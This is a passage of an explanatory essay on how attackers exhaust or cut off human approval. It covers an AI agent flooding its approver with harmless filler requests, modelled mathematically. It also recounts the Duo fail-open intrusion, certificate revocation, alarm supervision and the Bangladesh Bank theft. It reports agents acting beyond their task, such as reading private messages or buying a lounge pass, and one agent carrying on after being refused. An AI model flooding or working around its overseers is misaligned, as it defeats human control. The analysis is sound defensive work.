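Suppose an attacker hides one harmful action behind 50 harmless ones. A cautious guard escalates 88% of the harmless actions, so the reviewer sees 44 of them before the harmful one. The harmful action is therefore 45th, which is 20 past the reviewer's capacity of 25. This gives r = 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6, so the reviewer approves the harmful action 40% of the time.

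A selective guard escalates only 13 of the 50 harmless actions (26%), so the reviewer is still fresh when the harmful one arrives. The attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to make mistakes. With 110, the attack succeeds about 10% of the time, and by 250 it reaches the same 80% ceiling as under the cautious guard. Turan describes this as roughly double the headroom. The gain appears larger under the formula, because the cautious guard's reviewer starts to make mistakes after only 28 harmless actions.

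Much of that gain disappears if the attacker chooses the fillers well. The 26% is an average over routine actions, and the simulation assumes the attacker's fillers are typical. An attacker who finds out which harmless actions the guard escalates can use only those, and then 25 fillers exhaust the reviewer's capacity under either guard. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that Claude Code sends 84% fewer prompts when it automatically approves actions inside a sandbox. That reduction also comes from ordinary work, and an attacker who wants to generate prompts would pick actions that need to leave the sandbox.

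Turan uses the same formula to argue that escalating more actions can make an agent less safe even when nobody attacks it. A guard that escalates too few actions lets dangerous ones through without review, but escalating too many wears out the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions. Turan ran the model on 125 actions, 83 of them dangerous, and looked for the escalation rate that let the least danger through.

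| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three rows, escalating every action is worse than escalating only some. Tuning the guard helps less than raising the reviewer's capacity, though. For a reviewer with a capacity of 10, the guard's best setting saves 13 percentage points compared with escalating everything. Raising the capacity to 50 saves 30 points even if the guard still escalates every action, provided the company can find such a reviewer.

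The percentages mean little outside the model, because Turan weighted the 125 actions towards hard cases and the U-shape follows from assuming that reviewers tire in this way, as the paper acknowledges. The argument is still useful to designers because it shows how a flood can start without an attacker. In Turan's guard, the penalty for allowing a forbidden action is 50 times the penalty for raising a needless request. If the guard's designer also assumes that reviewers never tire, the policy with the lowest penalty is to ask about almost everything.

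Asking for approval less often can also let dangerous actions through. If the selective guard is the same guard that does best at a capacity of 25, as Turan indicates, then going by the figures, about 14 of the 83 dangerous actions run without a person seeing them. An attacker who can make an action resemble those 14 doesn't need to flood the approver.

Whether a flood ends in a fatigued approval or a timeout depends largely on the approver's pace. At three minutes a request, 44 fillers take more than two hours, and a 60-minute timeout expires before the manager reaches her capacity of 25. At 16 seconds each, she finishes the fillers in 12 minutes and reaches the harmful request after her reliability has dropped. A company that measures how long its approvers take can work out which outcome is the greater danger.

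### What studies of people have found

Neither Kodathala and colleagues nor Turan tested people, and both call for a human study. Other researchers have shown people approval requests, but without flooding them.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to decide on all 18 actions and approved 40.3% of the requests for these seven. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a language model passed on to them, including all seven, and approved 46.1%. A third group set rules in advance, saw about 11 requests each, and approved 66.8%.

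People who saw fewer requests approved more of the ones they should have questioned, which appears to contradict the fatigue model, but the groups differed in ways that limit the comparison. The 66.8% is not directly comparable because participants in that group saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action, which leaves out cases where they had already chosen "never". Yan also recruited extra people for that group alone. Comparing 40.3% with 46.1% is fairer, but the mix of requests still differed, with the extra actions making up seven of ten requests in one group and seven of 18 in the other.

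The study can't show whether Turan's curve is right, because no participant handled more than 18 requests and his reviewer begins to tire at 25. But its results are evidence against his assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything, which Turan concedes is optimistic. So are the results of Hossain and colleagues, whose volunteers made only 12 decisions each and still approved 24% of unsafe requests with the best of four screens.

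Some approvals in Yan's study were reasonable. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a step the task hadn't asked for but many travellers would welcome. Participants spent only about eight seconds on each of the 18 requests, though some might have taken longer if real money had been at stake.

Reports from users fit the idea that people stop reading prompts, but they don't show when. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of a permission system, reports that only three of 16 participants read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver rather than greater trust in the agent.

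Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the decline also builds up over more than one shift. Drawing on earlier automation research, they contend that people who rely on automated systems lose the skills they need to supervise them. If so, an approver doesn't return to full reliability every morning, and a model that counts only the requests handled so far overestimates the approver's reliability. Their position paper reports no experiment on floods.

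They recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue. In Turan's model, two people who take turns on the 44 fillers see 22 each, which is below the capacity of 25, so whoever gets the harmful request catches it. The attacker can respond by sending twice as many fillers, so rotation works best together with a cap.

### Merging duplicates and locking out requesters

If an agent sends the same request 20 times, the software can merge the copies into one. This also helps without an attack, since a faulty agent may keep retrying. An attacker can get around it by changing an amount or a file name in each request. Merging similar requests would catch more of these, but it could also batch a harmful payment with 19 harmless ones, and a single yes would then approve them all. Kodathala and colleagues merge only identical retries.

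Their defence also locks out a requester after three refusals. This rule suits push bombing, where the account owner wants none of the logins. It might have protected Uber's contractor if it had counted ignored requests as well as refused ones. It offers less protection against an agent that floods its approver with harmless filler requests, because the approver has good reason to approve them and the refusal count stays at zero.

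An agent can also trigger a lockout without an attacker. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set. A lockout would stop the requests, but someone would then have to investigate, as CISA advises for denied login prompts, to find out whether the agent was compromised or had just kept trying.

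### Filtering requests before they reach a person

Software can also reject some requests before the approver gets a notification. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes such a filter for agents that sign documents and code. A language model compares each proposed signature with the user's original instruction and blocks obvious mismatches without notifying anyone. Uncertain cases go to a person, as do requests where the user hasn't specified the exact document in advance. If the person doesn't answer before the timeout, the system refuses to sign. Each session also has a fixed limit on signatures, which was 15 in the paper's tests.

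The filter was much weaker against requests that looked plausible. In one test, the user gave the agent an open-ended task and the attacker's document had an unremarkable name. The filter approved all 264 attempted signatures. The attacks failed only because the system then required a person's approval, and the researchers counted sending a request to a person as stopping the attack. That is fair for a test of the software, but a tired approver could still have said yes. This kind of filter can keep a crude flood from reaching people, but believable requests will still get through.

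### The user code in CIBA

Another approach is to make the requester prove that the user wants a prompt. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard that the OpenID Foundation finalised in 2021, lets a program ask a login provider to send a prompt to a person's phone. It includes an optional user code, a secret such as a PIN that the user knows and the provider can check. If a provider requires the code, it won't send a prompt without it, so an attacker who knows only the victim's account name can't flood the victim with prompts.

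With an AI agent, the protection depends on who supplies the code. If the owner types it for every request, a compromised agent can't raise requests by itself, but an uncompromised agent working overnight can't either. If the agent stores the code so that it can work alone, an attacker who takes over the agent can attach the code to every filler request.

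## Cutting the line to the approver in Duo logins and burglar alarms

An attacker can cut the approval channel instead of flooding it, which would leave it working. The result then depends on what the system does when it can't reach the other end. Duo, Cisco's login check, for years let Windows users in when its software couldn't reach the Duo server. A monitored burglar alarm treats a lost connection as a fault that someone has to investigate.

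### The intrusion at a non-governmental organisation

FBI and CISA's *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Gain Network Access by Exploiting Default Multifactor Authentication* (2022) describes how intruders got past Duo at a non-governmental organisation (NGO), beginning as early as May 2021. They first guessed the simple password of an account that was no longer enrolled in Duo after a long period of inactivity. The NGO had never disabled the account in its Windows directory. Duo's default settings let a dormant account register a new device, so the intruders registered their own and could then approve the account's logins themselves.

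The attackers then exploited a known Windows flaw, PrintNightmare, to gain administrator rights. They used those rights to change a setting on a domain controller, a server that handles logins for a Windows network, so that Duo's requests no longer reached Duo's server. Duo for Windows failed open by default, so when it couldn't reach the server, a password alone was enough to log in to any active account on the domain.

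The intruders logged in to the NGO's private network as ordinary users and opened remote sessions on its domain controllers. They collected more passwords, bypassed Duo for those accounts in the same way, and then accessed the NGO's cloud storage and email.

Blocking Duo gave the attackers at the NGO access to accounts whose owners' phones they didn't have. The attacker at Uber needed a contractor to accept a prompt, and the contractor could see that something odd was happening. At the NGO, Duo's server never received the requests, so it sent no prompts.

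The FBI and CISA note that any multi-factor login product can fail open, not only Duo. They recommend requiring a second check for every user, disabling inactive accounts in both the directory and the login product, installing security updates, and watching for unauthorised changes to systems. They also tell organisations to review their settings to protect against failing open, but they don't tell everyone to fail closed.

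Failing closed might only have slowed these intruders down, because they had administrator rights and, according to Duo's FAQ, an administrator can change the fail mode after installation. Failing closed would do more against someone with less access. The same FAQ warns that a person sitting at a computer that fails open might get past Duo by unplugging the network cable. They would still need a Windows password, but that wouldn't be enough if the computer failed closed.

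Cisco responded that the intruders had used a combination of settings in Duo and Windows, not a vulnerability in Duo. That is accurate, since Duo's software behaved as documented, but it is little reassurance to a customer who never chose those settings. Cisco suggested that customers consider making Duo fail closed and that they set alerts for changed files on domain controllers. Such an alert could have exposed the intrusion whether the NGO's Duo setup failed open or closed.

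### Why a vendor would let people in

If a login check fails closed, an outage at the vendor locks out every customer's staff, including the administrators who might fix the problem. Duo's *Guide to Business Continuity Preparedness* (2026) notes that a firewall problem or a construction company digging through a fibre cable can make the service unreachable. It recommends that customers who use Duo with Microsoft's cloud login service, which always fails closed, keep emergency accounts that don't depend on Duo, though those accounts then need their own protection.

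Failing closed may be less disruptive than it sounds. Duo reports uptime above 99.99% for more than four years, which means less than 53 minutes of outage a year. A company that failed closed would lose about that much working time to Duo's outages, plus any time lost to breaks in its own network.

Duo advises customers to fail closed if a law, a contract or the sensitivity of their data always requires a second check, and allows failing open where the rules are looser. An administrator following this advice weighs how bad a login without the second check would be against how much an outage would disrupt work. The listed factors don't include the chance that someone caused the outage in order to log in.

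Duo calls failing open "fail safe" and failing closed "fail secure", but when AWS recommends a safe fallback for an agent's unanswered request, it typically means blocking the action. Two engineers could therefore agree that a system should "fail safe" and configure it in opposite ways.

Duo's fail mode applies only when the server is unreachable. If the server responds but push notifications aren't reaching phones, the user can't log in under either setting. An attacker who blocks one person's phone therefore gains nothing directly, but may benefit from how administrators react. Duo's suggested workarounds for such failures include letting some users skip the second check and blocking Duo at the company's own firewall to trigger the fail mode. On a system that fails open, the firewall block has the same effect as the change the NGO's intruders made.

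An attacker who keeps logins failing for long enough may get an administrator to remove the check. Duo tells customers with strict requirements not to let users skip it. For one product, Duo also offers a bypass that ends automatically, after one hour by default and four at most, which makes it safer than a firewall rule that someone has to remember to delete.

### Duo's default today

Duo changed the Windows default almost two years after the advisory. According to Duo's release notes, version 4.3.0, from 27 February 2024, fails closed on new installations. One of its two installers also switched existing machines to fail closed when they upgraded. Six weeks later Duo listed this as a corrected issue, and from version 4.3.1 the installer keeps the existing setting. A company that installed Duo in 2021, left the default alone and later upgraded straight to 4.3.1 probably still fails open.

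Duo's documentation is inconsistent about the default for new machines too. The installation guide lists fail closed as the default from version 4.3.0. The FAQ agrees in one place but lists fail open in three others, including the table of command-line options for version 5.0.0. As with OpenClaw's contradictory manual, the administrator has to check the setting on each machine.

In a security advisory, Duo (2019) disclosed a defect that could make a Windows machine fail open even though its owner had set it to fail closed. The defect appeared after someone manually changed the machine's offline settings. A customer found it, and Duo fixed it in version 4.0.5. Checking the setting may therefore not be enough, and the reliable test is to disconnect a machine from the network and try to log in.

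Duo also has an offline access feature that keeps the second check when the connection is down. A user registers a phone passcode or a security key that the computer can verify without reaching Duo's server, so someone who cuts the connection still has to pass a second check. But the fail mode still applies to users who haven't set up offline access, so on a machine that fails open they can log in with only a password. Duo suggests that customers who plan to use offline access turn off fail open.

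A lost check is also harder to notice when the system fails open. In January 2026, Cisco warned customers that some Duo applications would lose contact with Duo's service after 31 March unless updated, because the certificates they relied on were expiring. Applications that failed open would let users in without Duo, and the others would block them. (Duo says Windows Logon was not affected.) Staff who can't log in will complain within minutes, but they may not mention a missing login step for months.

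The customer's own machine applies the fail mode, and Duo recommends that customers monitor their logs for its use. The Authentication Proxy, a Duo program that sits between a company's systems and Duo's service, records each login it allows under the fail mode. But if nobody has set up an alert, the record may go unread until after an intrusion.

According to Internet2, a US research and education network, a service that relies on another organisation's login system can't tell whether that system skipped the second check unless the login message confirms that the user passed it. Internet2 advises documenting whether the login system fails open, and says services that object to failing open should preferably request the second check explicitly.

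### Revoked certificates and browsers that carried on

Web browsers offer a clearer example of a check that fails when it matters. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority, which can revoke the certificate if someone steals the site's private key. When connecting to a site, browsers used to check with the authority's server whether the certificate had been revoked, and most carried on if no answer came. Refusing to connect would have made websites unreachable whenever the authority's server was down, and would have caused trouble on hotel and airport networks that block most traffic until the guest logs in.

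A thief with a stolen key can impersonate the website only to people whose connections they can intercept, and intercepting a connection also lets them block the revocation query. The check therefore worked mostly against thieves who had no way to use the key. The NGO's intruders needed administrator rights before they could cut Duo off, but the certificate thief needs no further access to block the check.

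Browser makers have largely moved the check onto the user's own computer. Chrome stopped making these queries routinely in 2012, and Google instead sends it a list of selected revoked certificates. Since 2025, Firefox has downloaded a compressed record of nearly all revocations. To defeat the check, an attacker must now block the browser's updates beforehand and keep blocking them, instead of blocking a single query. This is hard if the victim also uses other networks.

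Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage from revocations the browser misses. Since March 2026, new certificates for public websites can last at most 200 days, and from March 2029 the limit will be 47 days. The browser rejects an expired certificate even if it has received nothing from the authority, so silence eventually leads to refusal, although a thief can use the stolen key until then.

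### How an alarm notices that its line is dead

A monitored alarm connects a building to an alarm receiving centre that is staffed day and night. If the alarm sent messages only when it detected a burglar, the centre couldn't tell whether silence meant a cut line or no burglary. The alarm and the centre therefore exchange test messages, and a missing message counts as a fault. This makes the line a supervised channel. According to IFSEC Global, a security trade publication, the checks can run continuously, at intervals or whenever the alarm's status changes. The alarm, the centre or the transmission system between them can carry them out.

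The rules come from the European standard EN 50136-1, published in Slovenia by the national standards body SIST (2012). It defines reporting time as the time from a fault in the transmission system until both the receiving centre and the alarm in the building have the fault information. Its definition of signalling security includes preventing or detecting deliberate attempts to block an alarm, which would cover cutting the line.

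EN 50136-1 has ten categories of transmission system, six with one path to the centre and four with two. *Guidance on fire alarm routing connections to an ARC and relevant standards* (2023), from Britain's Fire Industry Association, gives reporting times from 32 days to 90 seconds. The table applies some of them to a line that a burglar cuts at 6 p.m. on a Friday.

| Maximum reporting time | Where it applies | Latest time the centre learns of the cut |
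|---|---|---|
| 32 days | Slowest end of the EN 50136-1 range | 6 p.m. on a Tuesday, more than four weeks later |
| 25 hours | Category SP2, with a single path | 7 p.m. on Saturday |
| 90 seconds | Fire alarm equipment under a separate standard, EN 54-21 | 90 seconds after 6 p.m. on Friday |

Suppose the burglar needs 20 minutes inside. If the alarm sends a test message every 25 hours and the burglar cuts the line at a random moment, the chance that a test falls due before they leave is about 1 in 75. A burglar who knows the schedule can cut the line just after a test and have nearly 25 hours until the next one. With a 90-second reporting time, the centre learns of the cut when the burglar still needs more than 18 minutes, though someone then has to reach the building.

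A missed test doesn't show why the line failed, and ordinary failures are common. FIA's examples include changed firewall settings, equipment upgrades and people unplugging network cables. The fire standard requires 98% availability, measured across all the systems a provider runs, so an average line could be down for a week each year and still comply. A centre that treated every lost line as a burglary would often send people out to ordinary faults.

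Two paths help because an accident rarely breaks both at once. FIA notes that two paths with 96% availability each can meet the 98% requirement. If they failed independently, both would be down only 0.16% of the time. For the two-path categories, EN 50136-1 requires technologies chosen so that a failure or tampering at one point can't disable both paths. FIA warns that an installer can easily get this wrong. If the building's telephone line runs over the internet and the second path uses the same local network, one broken router disconnects both.

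FIA also quotes a British fire code under which the panel in the building doesn't have to show the loss of one of two paths. That is reasonable for fire alarms, since the failure of one path doesn't prompt a fire to cut the other. But a burglar who finds one path down may go on to cut the second, so someone should see the first loss as an early warning.

An attacker could also leave the line intact and replace the alarm's transmitter with a device that keeps sending normal test messages. EN 50136-1 addresses this with authentication, in which the transmitter exchanges a code that a substitute wouldn't have. *Alarm systems* (2017), guidance from CENELEC, the European body behind the standard, lists information security measures such as key management and access control as mandatory for some of the higher categories. FIA considers protection against substitution and interception less important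 for fire alarms than for security systems.

The fire standard also requires the centre to acknowledge an alarm. If the acknowledgement doesn't arrive, the equipment in the building shows a fault. The fault warning is useful when someone is there to see it, but burglars usually prefer empty buildings. FIA mentions a second path as an option for sites that are unstaffed for long periods, where a repair may take time.

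A burglar alarm has no pending action to refuse, so its designers could only decide whom to alert and how quickly. A login check, or an agent with a payment waiting for approval, can refuse the action and also alert someone.

### What happens after the fifth false fault

When a supervised line is cut, it triggers an alert that a person has to act on, so an attacker can still target that person's attention. For example, a burglar could disturb a warehouse's line on four successive nights without going in. Each time, the centre phones the keyholder, the person the owner has named to attend, who drives out and finds nothing wrong. On the fifth night, the keyholder assumes the line is faulty again and stays home.

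A design that produces many false faults makes this easier. A line tested every 90 seconds carries 960 tests a day. If one test message in 10,000 goes missing by chance and the centre reports every miss, a centre watching 10,000 such lines would see about 960 false faults a day. A fault caused by a burglar would be hard to pick out among them.

The centre could instead test every 45 seconds and report a fault only after two misses in a row. It would still detect a cut within about 90 seconds, but chance faults across all 10,000 lines would fall to roughly one every five days. That figure assumes each message is lost independently. In practice losses come in runs, for instance when a router restarts, so the improvement would be smaller. The change also wouldn't stop an attacker from causing faults, because they can block the line for two tests in a row.

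Response rules for repeated false alarms can help an attacker. In the UK, police generally attend a burglar alarm only after a confirmed activation, for example when a second detector has triggered. They stop responding to a system after three false calls in twelve months, until the owner fixes the cause. This saves officers' time and pushes owners to fix bad alarms, but someone who can set off confirmed false alarms from outside can use the rule to stop the police from coming. A line fault alone usually brings the keyholder rather than the police, so repeated faults are more likely to wear out the keyholder.

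Insurers are often stricter about faults. British business policies commonly require a keyholder to attend when an alarm loses its connection, and forbid the owner to leave the premises unattended until it works again, unless the insurer agrees. The keyholder therefore has to stay on the fifth night even if the first four were false alarms. A burglar who cuts the line can still force the owner to have the building guarded for another night, but won't find it empty.

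## Hidden confirmations and a chosen weekend in the Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves tried to take nearly $1 billion from the account that Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, holds at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), and they got $81 million. Malware hid the messages that would have alerted staff in Dhaka, and the banks involved closed one after another for weekends and a holiday.

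Much of the public information about the break-in comes from a criminal complaint that the US Department of Justice filed in 2018 against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. No court has tested it against him because he had returned to North Korea years before the charges, as BBC's *The Lazarus heist* reports. Most of the clock times come from Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), filed in its lawsuit against Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), the Philippine bank that received the $81 million. The lawsuit gives one side's account, and Reuters' *Fed backs Bangladesh as cyber-heist lawsuit kicks off* (2019) reports that RCBC called it baseless.

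| February 2016 | Dhaka | New York | Manila | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 | Open until evening | Open | Open | New York receives the thieves' orders and pays five |
| Friday 5 | Weekend | Open | Open | New York's questions go unanswered |
| Saturday 6 | Weekend | Closed | Closed | Dhaka discovers the theft and emails New York |
| Sunday 7 | Open | Closed | Closed | Dhaka still cannot send formal stop requests |
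| Monday 8 | Open | Open | Closed for Chinese New Year | Dhaka sends the stop requests |
| Tuesday 9 | Open | Open | Open | RCBC reads them, and the accounts are emptied |

### Thirty-five orders in one day

Banks send each other payment instructions over a network called Swift. According to the Department of Justice, the thieves posed as a job applicant in early 2015 and emailed Bangladesh Bank's staff a link to a file, which at least three of the bank's computers tried to download. The thieves reached the bank's Swift system on 29 January 2016, six days before the theft, and could then send orders that passed every check of whether a message came from Bangladesh Bank.

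The thieves logged in at 8:36 p.m. on Thursday, after most of the staff had gone home. New York is 11 hours behind Dhaka, so the working day there was just beginning. Over the next two hours they sent 36 orders. The New York Fed rejected 35 of them because they didn't name the intermediary bank that was supposed to pass the money on. The thieves added the missing details and resent 34, apparently forgetting one.

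Adding the one order that was complete from the start gives the 35 orders in most accounts of the theft. Das and Spicer (2016) instead report in *NY Fed first rejected cyber-heist transfers, then moved $81 million* that New York rejected all 35 at first, but the sources agree on the outcome.

| Orders | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $81 million | New York paid them, and the money went to accounts at RCBC |
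| 1 | $20 million | New York paid it, and the receiving bank in Sri Lanka sent the money back |
| 30 | $850 million | New York held them and never paid |

The four payments to RCBC left New York within 36 minutes, between 12:26 and 1:02 p.m.

### New York's two defaults

The New York Fed paid the first five orders without asking anyone in Dhaka to reconfirm them. The Daily Star's *NY Fed responds, defends its role* quotes the Fed's explanation to Congresswoman Carolyn Maloney, who had asked why. The Fed doesn't ask central banks to reconfirm their instructions unless there is a serious formatting error or a manual review raises a question. It sends the customer a notice immediately after each payment and considers the customer responsible for reading it, so the payment stands if the customer doesn't react.

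The other 30 orders set off the Fed's sanctions screening that afternoon. Employees reviewed them manually, found them suspicious and decided not to pay until Dhaka explained what they were for. Das and Spicer report in a longer investigation for Reuters that the Fed sent a question about 12 of them at the end of the New York day, when it was nearly 4 a.m. on Friday in Dhaka. The Fed didn't pay because it received no reply.

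Because no answer came, $850 million stayed in the account under orders that were waiting for one, while $101 million remained on its way to the recipients under orders that had never needed an answer.

On Friday the Fed reviewed Thursday's completed payments and sent two more messages, one about four of the five payments it had made and another about the 30 it was holding. Nobody answered these either. Asking about the completed payments could not by itself recover the money, and The Daily Star notes that the Fed didn't explain to Maloney why it hadn't asked the receiving banks to stop it.

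A former Fed employee told Das and Spicer that customers like Bangladesh Bank could take up to three days to respond, so a day without a reply was not unusual. The payment instructions were much stranger. In the eight months to January, Bangladesh Bank had sent 285, none to an individual. It now appeared to have sent about a month's worth in a day, most to individuals.

The Fed also sent its questions only over Swift, to the system that the thieves controlled. A phone call to a known number in Dhaka would have avoided the malware, though someone would still have had to answer it.

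### An empty printer tray

Bangladesh Bank kept local records of its Swift messages on paper printouts and in a database. The Department of Justice describes malware that interfered with both. When the thieves logged out at 3:59 a.m. on Friday, their software began deleting files and disabled the printer.

Friday is the first day of the weekend in Bangladesh, but Das and Spicer, citing a police report, write that a joint director came in at about 10:30 a.m. to collect the latest Swift acknowledgements. The printer tray was empty, and printing them manually didn't work either. According to the South China Morning Post's *Faulty printer and software led to theft of US$81 million from Bangladesh*, he told the police that such glitches had happened before, so he assumed it was an ordinary fault. He asked colleagues to fix it and left at about 11:15. By 12:30 they had gone home too, leaving the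 repair for later.

If the printer had been working, the joint director would have picked up the Fed's payment notices and its first question on Friday morning, so choosing a weekend would not have been enough. He arrived at 12:30 p.m. Manila time, on a normal working day there. Bangladesh Bank puts the first large transfer out of the thieves' accounts at 3:13 p.m. in Manila. Staff would have had more than two and a half hours before that transfer to ask RCBC to freeze the money, though RCBC might not have agreed.

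The printer's empty tray was a warning, like a missed test message from a monitored burglar alarm. Someone at the bank noticed the missing printouts within hours. An alarm centre would have sent a keyholder to check, but the bank apparently had no rule for what to do beyond repairing the printer. A useful rule would have required staff to confirm the night's payments by another route before going home.

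That rule works only if the loss is visible. In late 2015, the same group attacked a Vietnamese bank where employees read their Swift records as PDF files. The Department of Justice says malware checked each file as an employee opened it and altered any that would have revealed a fraudulent message. The employee saw a normal-looking document and so had no fault to report.

In Dhaka, the Swift software wouldn't start on Saturday morning, and staff didn't manage to print the messages until about 12:30 p.m. They then saw the fraudulent payments and the Fed's questions together. (Someone had shut the server down on Friday. This upset the malware's schedule for erasing itself, which left investigators a copy.)

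### Stop requests that nobody read

The staff in Dhaka now needed an answer from the Fed in New York, where it was 1:30 a.m. on Saturday. With Swift still not working properly, they looked for contact details on the Fed's website. They sent three emails to an address that the Fed monitored only during weekday business hours. The first said that their system had been hacked and asked the Fed to stop all payments. They also sent a fax and made several calls, again to numbers meant for weekdays. Nobody at the Fed responded, and the completed payments stood.

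The contract with the Fed gave Bangladesh Bank little protection. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, the Fed had to make "reasonable efforts" to halt fraudulent payments, but only after a "reasonable opportunity to act" on the customer's request. It was liable for an unauthorised payment only if it had skipped the agreed authentication or acted in bad faith. A request sent at a weekend could therefore go unread without the Fed necessarily breaking the contract.

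Bangladesh Bank got Swift working again on Monday, but the money had been in Manila since Friday. Its message reached the Fed at about 1 a.m. New York time, and staff would have seen it when they came in at 7:30. Bangladesh Bank also wrote to the three American banks that had passed the money on. According to a Bangladesh Bank document described in Financial Advisor, Wells Fargo replied that day, Bank of New York Mellon replied on Tuesday that it couldn't find the transaction, and Citigroup didn't reply to four messages.

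The stop requests to RCBC went out just after 5 p.m. in Dhaka, which was 7 p.m. on a public holiday in Manila. RCBC wasn't connected to Swift at the time. Bangladesh Bank alleges that someone had logged RCBC off early on Sunday to avoid receiving such requests. RCBC logged back on at 9:11 a.m. on Tuesday.

The long weekend had delayed the withdrawals as well as the response. About $22.7 million had left the original accounts on Friday, but $58.2 million was still there when RCBC opened on Tuesday, and the stop requests were waiting. The money could still be withdrawn because an RCBC account stayed usable until someone placed a hold on it. The first withdrawal that day, of $15.2 million, was at 10:24 a.m. RCBC's settlements department said it began forwarding the requests to the branch at 10:59. Another $42.9 million left between 11:19 and 11:37. When managers imposed a hold at 3:31 p.m.,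 only about $68,000 was left.

RCBC had already frozen these accounts once. On Friday evening, employees noticed millions of dollars arriving in accounts that had been idle since they were opened the previous May, and the bank placed a hold. A senior executive had the hold lifted within about 45 minutes, after the branch vouched for the customers. Bangladesh Bank treats this as evidence that people inside RCBC were complicit in the theft. If they were, a stricter default would have helped little, because an insider with the authority to lift a hold can do so however it was imposed.

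### The choice of a Thursday evening

Strong circumstantial evidence suggests that the thieves planned around the calendar. They had months to act and began just as Dhaka's weekend started. The Department of Justice also found that someone using an account linked to the group had looked up a correspondent bank's time zone days before a 2016 theft in which the group meant to use that bank.

Suppose the people who must answer are reachable for 90% of the hours in a week. A request sent at a random time has a 10% chance of reaching nobody, which a designer may well accept. But anyone can find out when offices close, so an attacker can send every request during the other 10%. Averages over ordinary requests therefore understate the risk from a hostile one, whether it goes to a central bank or to a finance manager with an $18,000 invoice waiting on a Friday evening.

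### Checks that saved $870 million

The first check the thieves met was for format, and it only delayed them. They lost about two hours correcting 35 orders, but the Fed then accepted a properly formatted version of the same request.

The sanctions check did far more to limit the theft, largely by luck. RCBC's branch was in Jupiter Street, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. Das and Spicer quote a person familiar with the Fed's handling of the case who called it a "total fluke" that the Fed didn't pay out the full $951 million. The Fed told Maloney that the screening is designed to keep the Fed itself from sending dollars to sanctioned recipients, not to protect customers from unauthorised transfers.

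It isn't clear exactly how the match worked. The Fed says its screening flagged the 30 orders on Thursday afternoon, while Das and Spicer report that the name raised the alarm during Friday's review. They also report that "Jupiter" appeared in the four orders to RCBC that the Fed paid. Months later, Maloney was still asking what made the paid orders different from the others.

The third check was at Pan Asia Banking Corporation in Sri Lanka. Employees there stopped the $20 million transfer to a "Shalika Fundation" because of the misspelling and the unusual amount, then sent the money back. The Department of Justice also credits the receiving bank, though the South China Morning Post reported at the time that the bank had acted at Bangladesh Bank's request.

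The sanctions match and the misspelling both led someone to hold the money before the recipient could use it, and neither hold needed a reply from Dhaka. These triggers were accidental, but the Fed had a standing rule that a questioned order waits for an answer. A fraud check could have used the same rule with a better trigger, such as a month's worth of orders arriving in one morning. Credit card companies look for unusual patterns as payments happen, whereas the Fed usually looked the next day. Spicer and Finkle (2016), in *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New York Fed feared such cyber attacks*, found that the Fed's security officials had considered an attack of this kind and judged it unlikely.

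### A hotline, mandatory controls and a second record

The two central banks tightened security on transfers right after the theft, according to American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says*. By August they had agreed to withdraw the additional measures, according to two sources cited in Reuters' *NY Fed and Bangladesh’s Central Bank Are Scaling Back Cybersecurity Measures* (2016). The Fed also set up a 24-hour emergency hotline for its roughly 250 account holders. With a hotline, Bangladesh Bank could have reached the New York Fed on Saturday, but it would not have helped on Friday, because nobody in Dhaka yet knew of anything to report.

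Swift made a set of security controls mandatory for its customers. The 2026 version has 26 mandatory and 6 advisory controls, according to Deloitte, and every customer must declare its level of compliance each year, supported by an independent assessment. According to Swift's *Updates to the Policy provide further clarity and additional information*, customers can share their declarations with each other, and Swift may report non-compliant customers to their supervisors. The framework has long centred on a secure zone that separates a bank's Swift systems from the rest of its network. This makes it harder for thieves to get from an employee's email to the payment system, as they did in Dhaka, but it doesn't settle what a bank should do when a question goes unanswered.

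Swift's other measure, its Daily Validation Reports, directly addresses hidden confirmations by showing a bank what it has sent and received according to Swift's own records. Finextra's *Swift introduces Daily Validation reports to help combat fraudulent messages* (2017) announced the reports a year after the theft. One type totals the day's activity by currency, country and counterparty, and another, according to Swift, picks out large or unusual payments and new combinations of parties. Swift's *Helping customer detect fraudulent payments* explains that the reports go to payments and compliance teams through a separate channel, so they remain available even if an intruder has altered the bank's local records.

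An intruder who controls a bank's payment computer can delete its database entries and stop its printer, but Swift keeps its own copy of the records on separate machines. To hide the theft, the intruder would also have to interfere with Swift's report before employees read it. The Vietnamese case suggests how that might happen if employees open the report on an infected computer, so they should read it on a computer that isn't involved in making payments.

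Swift issues the reports once a day, and the four payments to RCBC took 36 minutes, so a report would not have kept the money in New York. It could, however, have shown staff in Dhaka on Friday that the empty printer tray meant more than a printer fault. Customers log in to Swift's website to read the reports, so the joint director would have needed access and instructions to check them before he left at 11:15.

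## Blockchain systems where silence counts as consent

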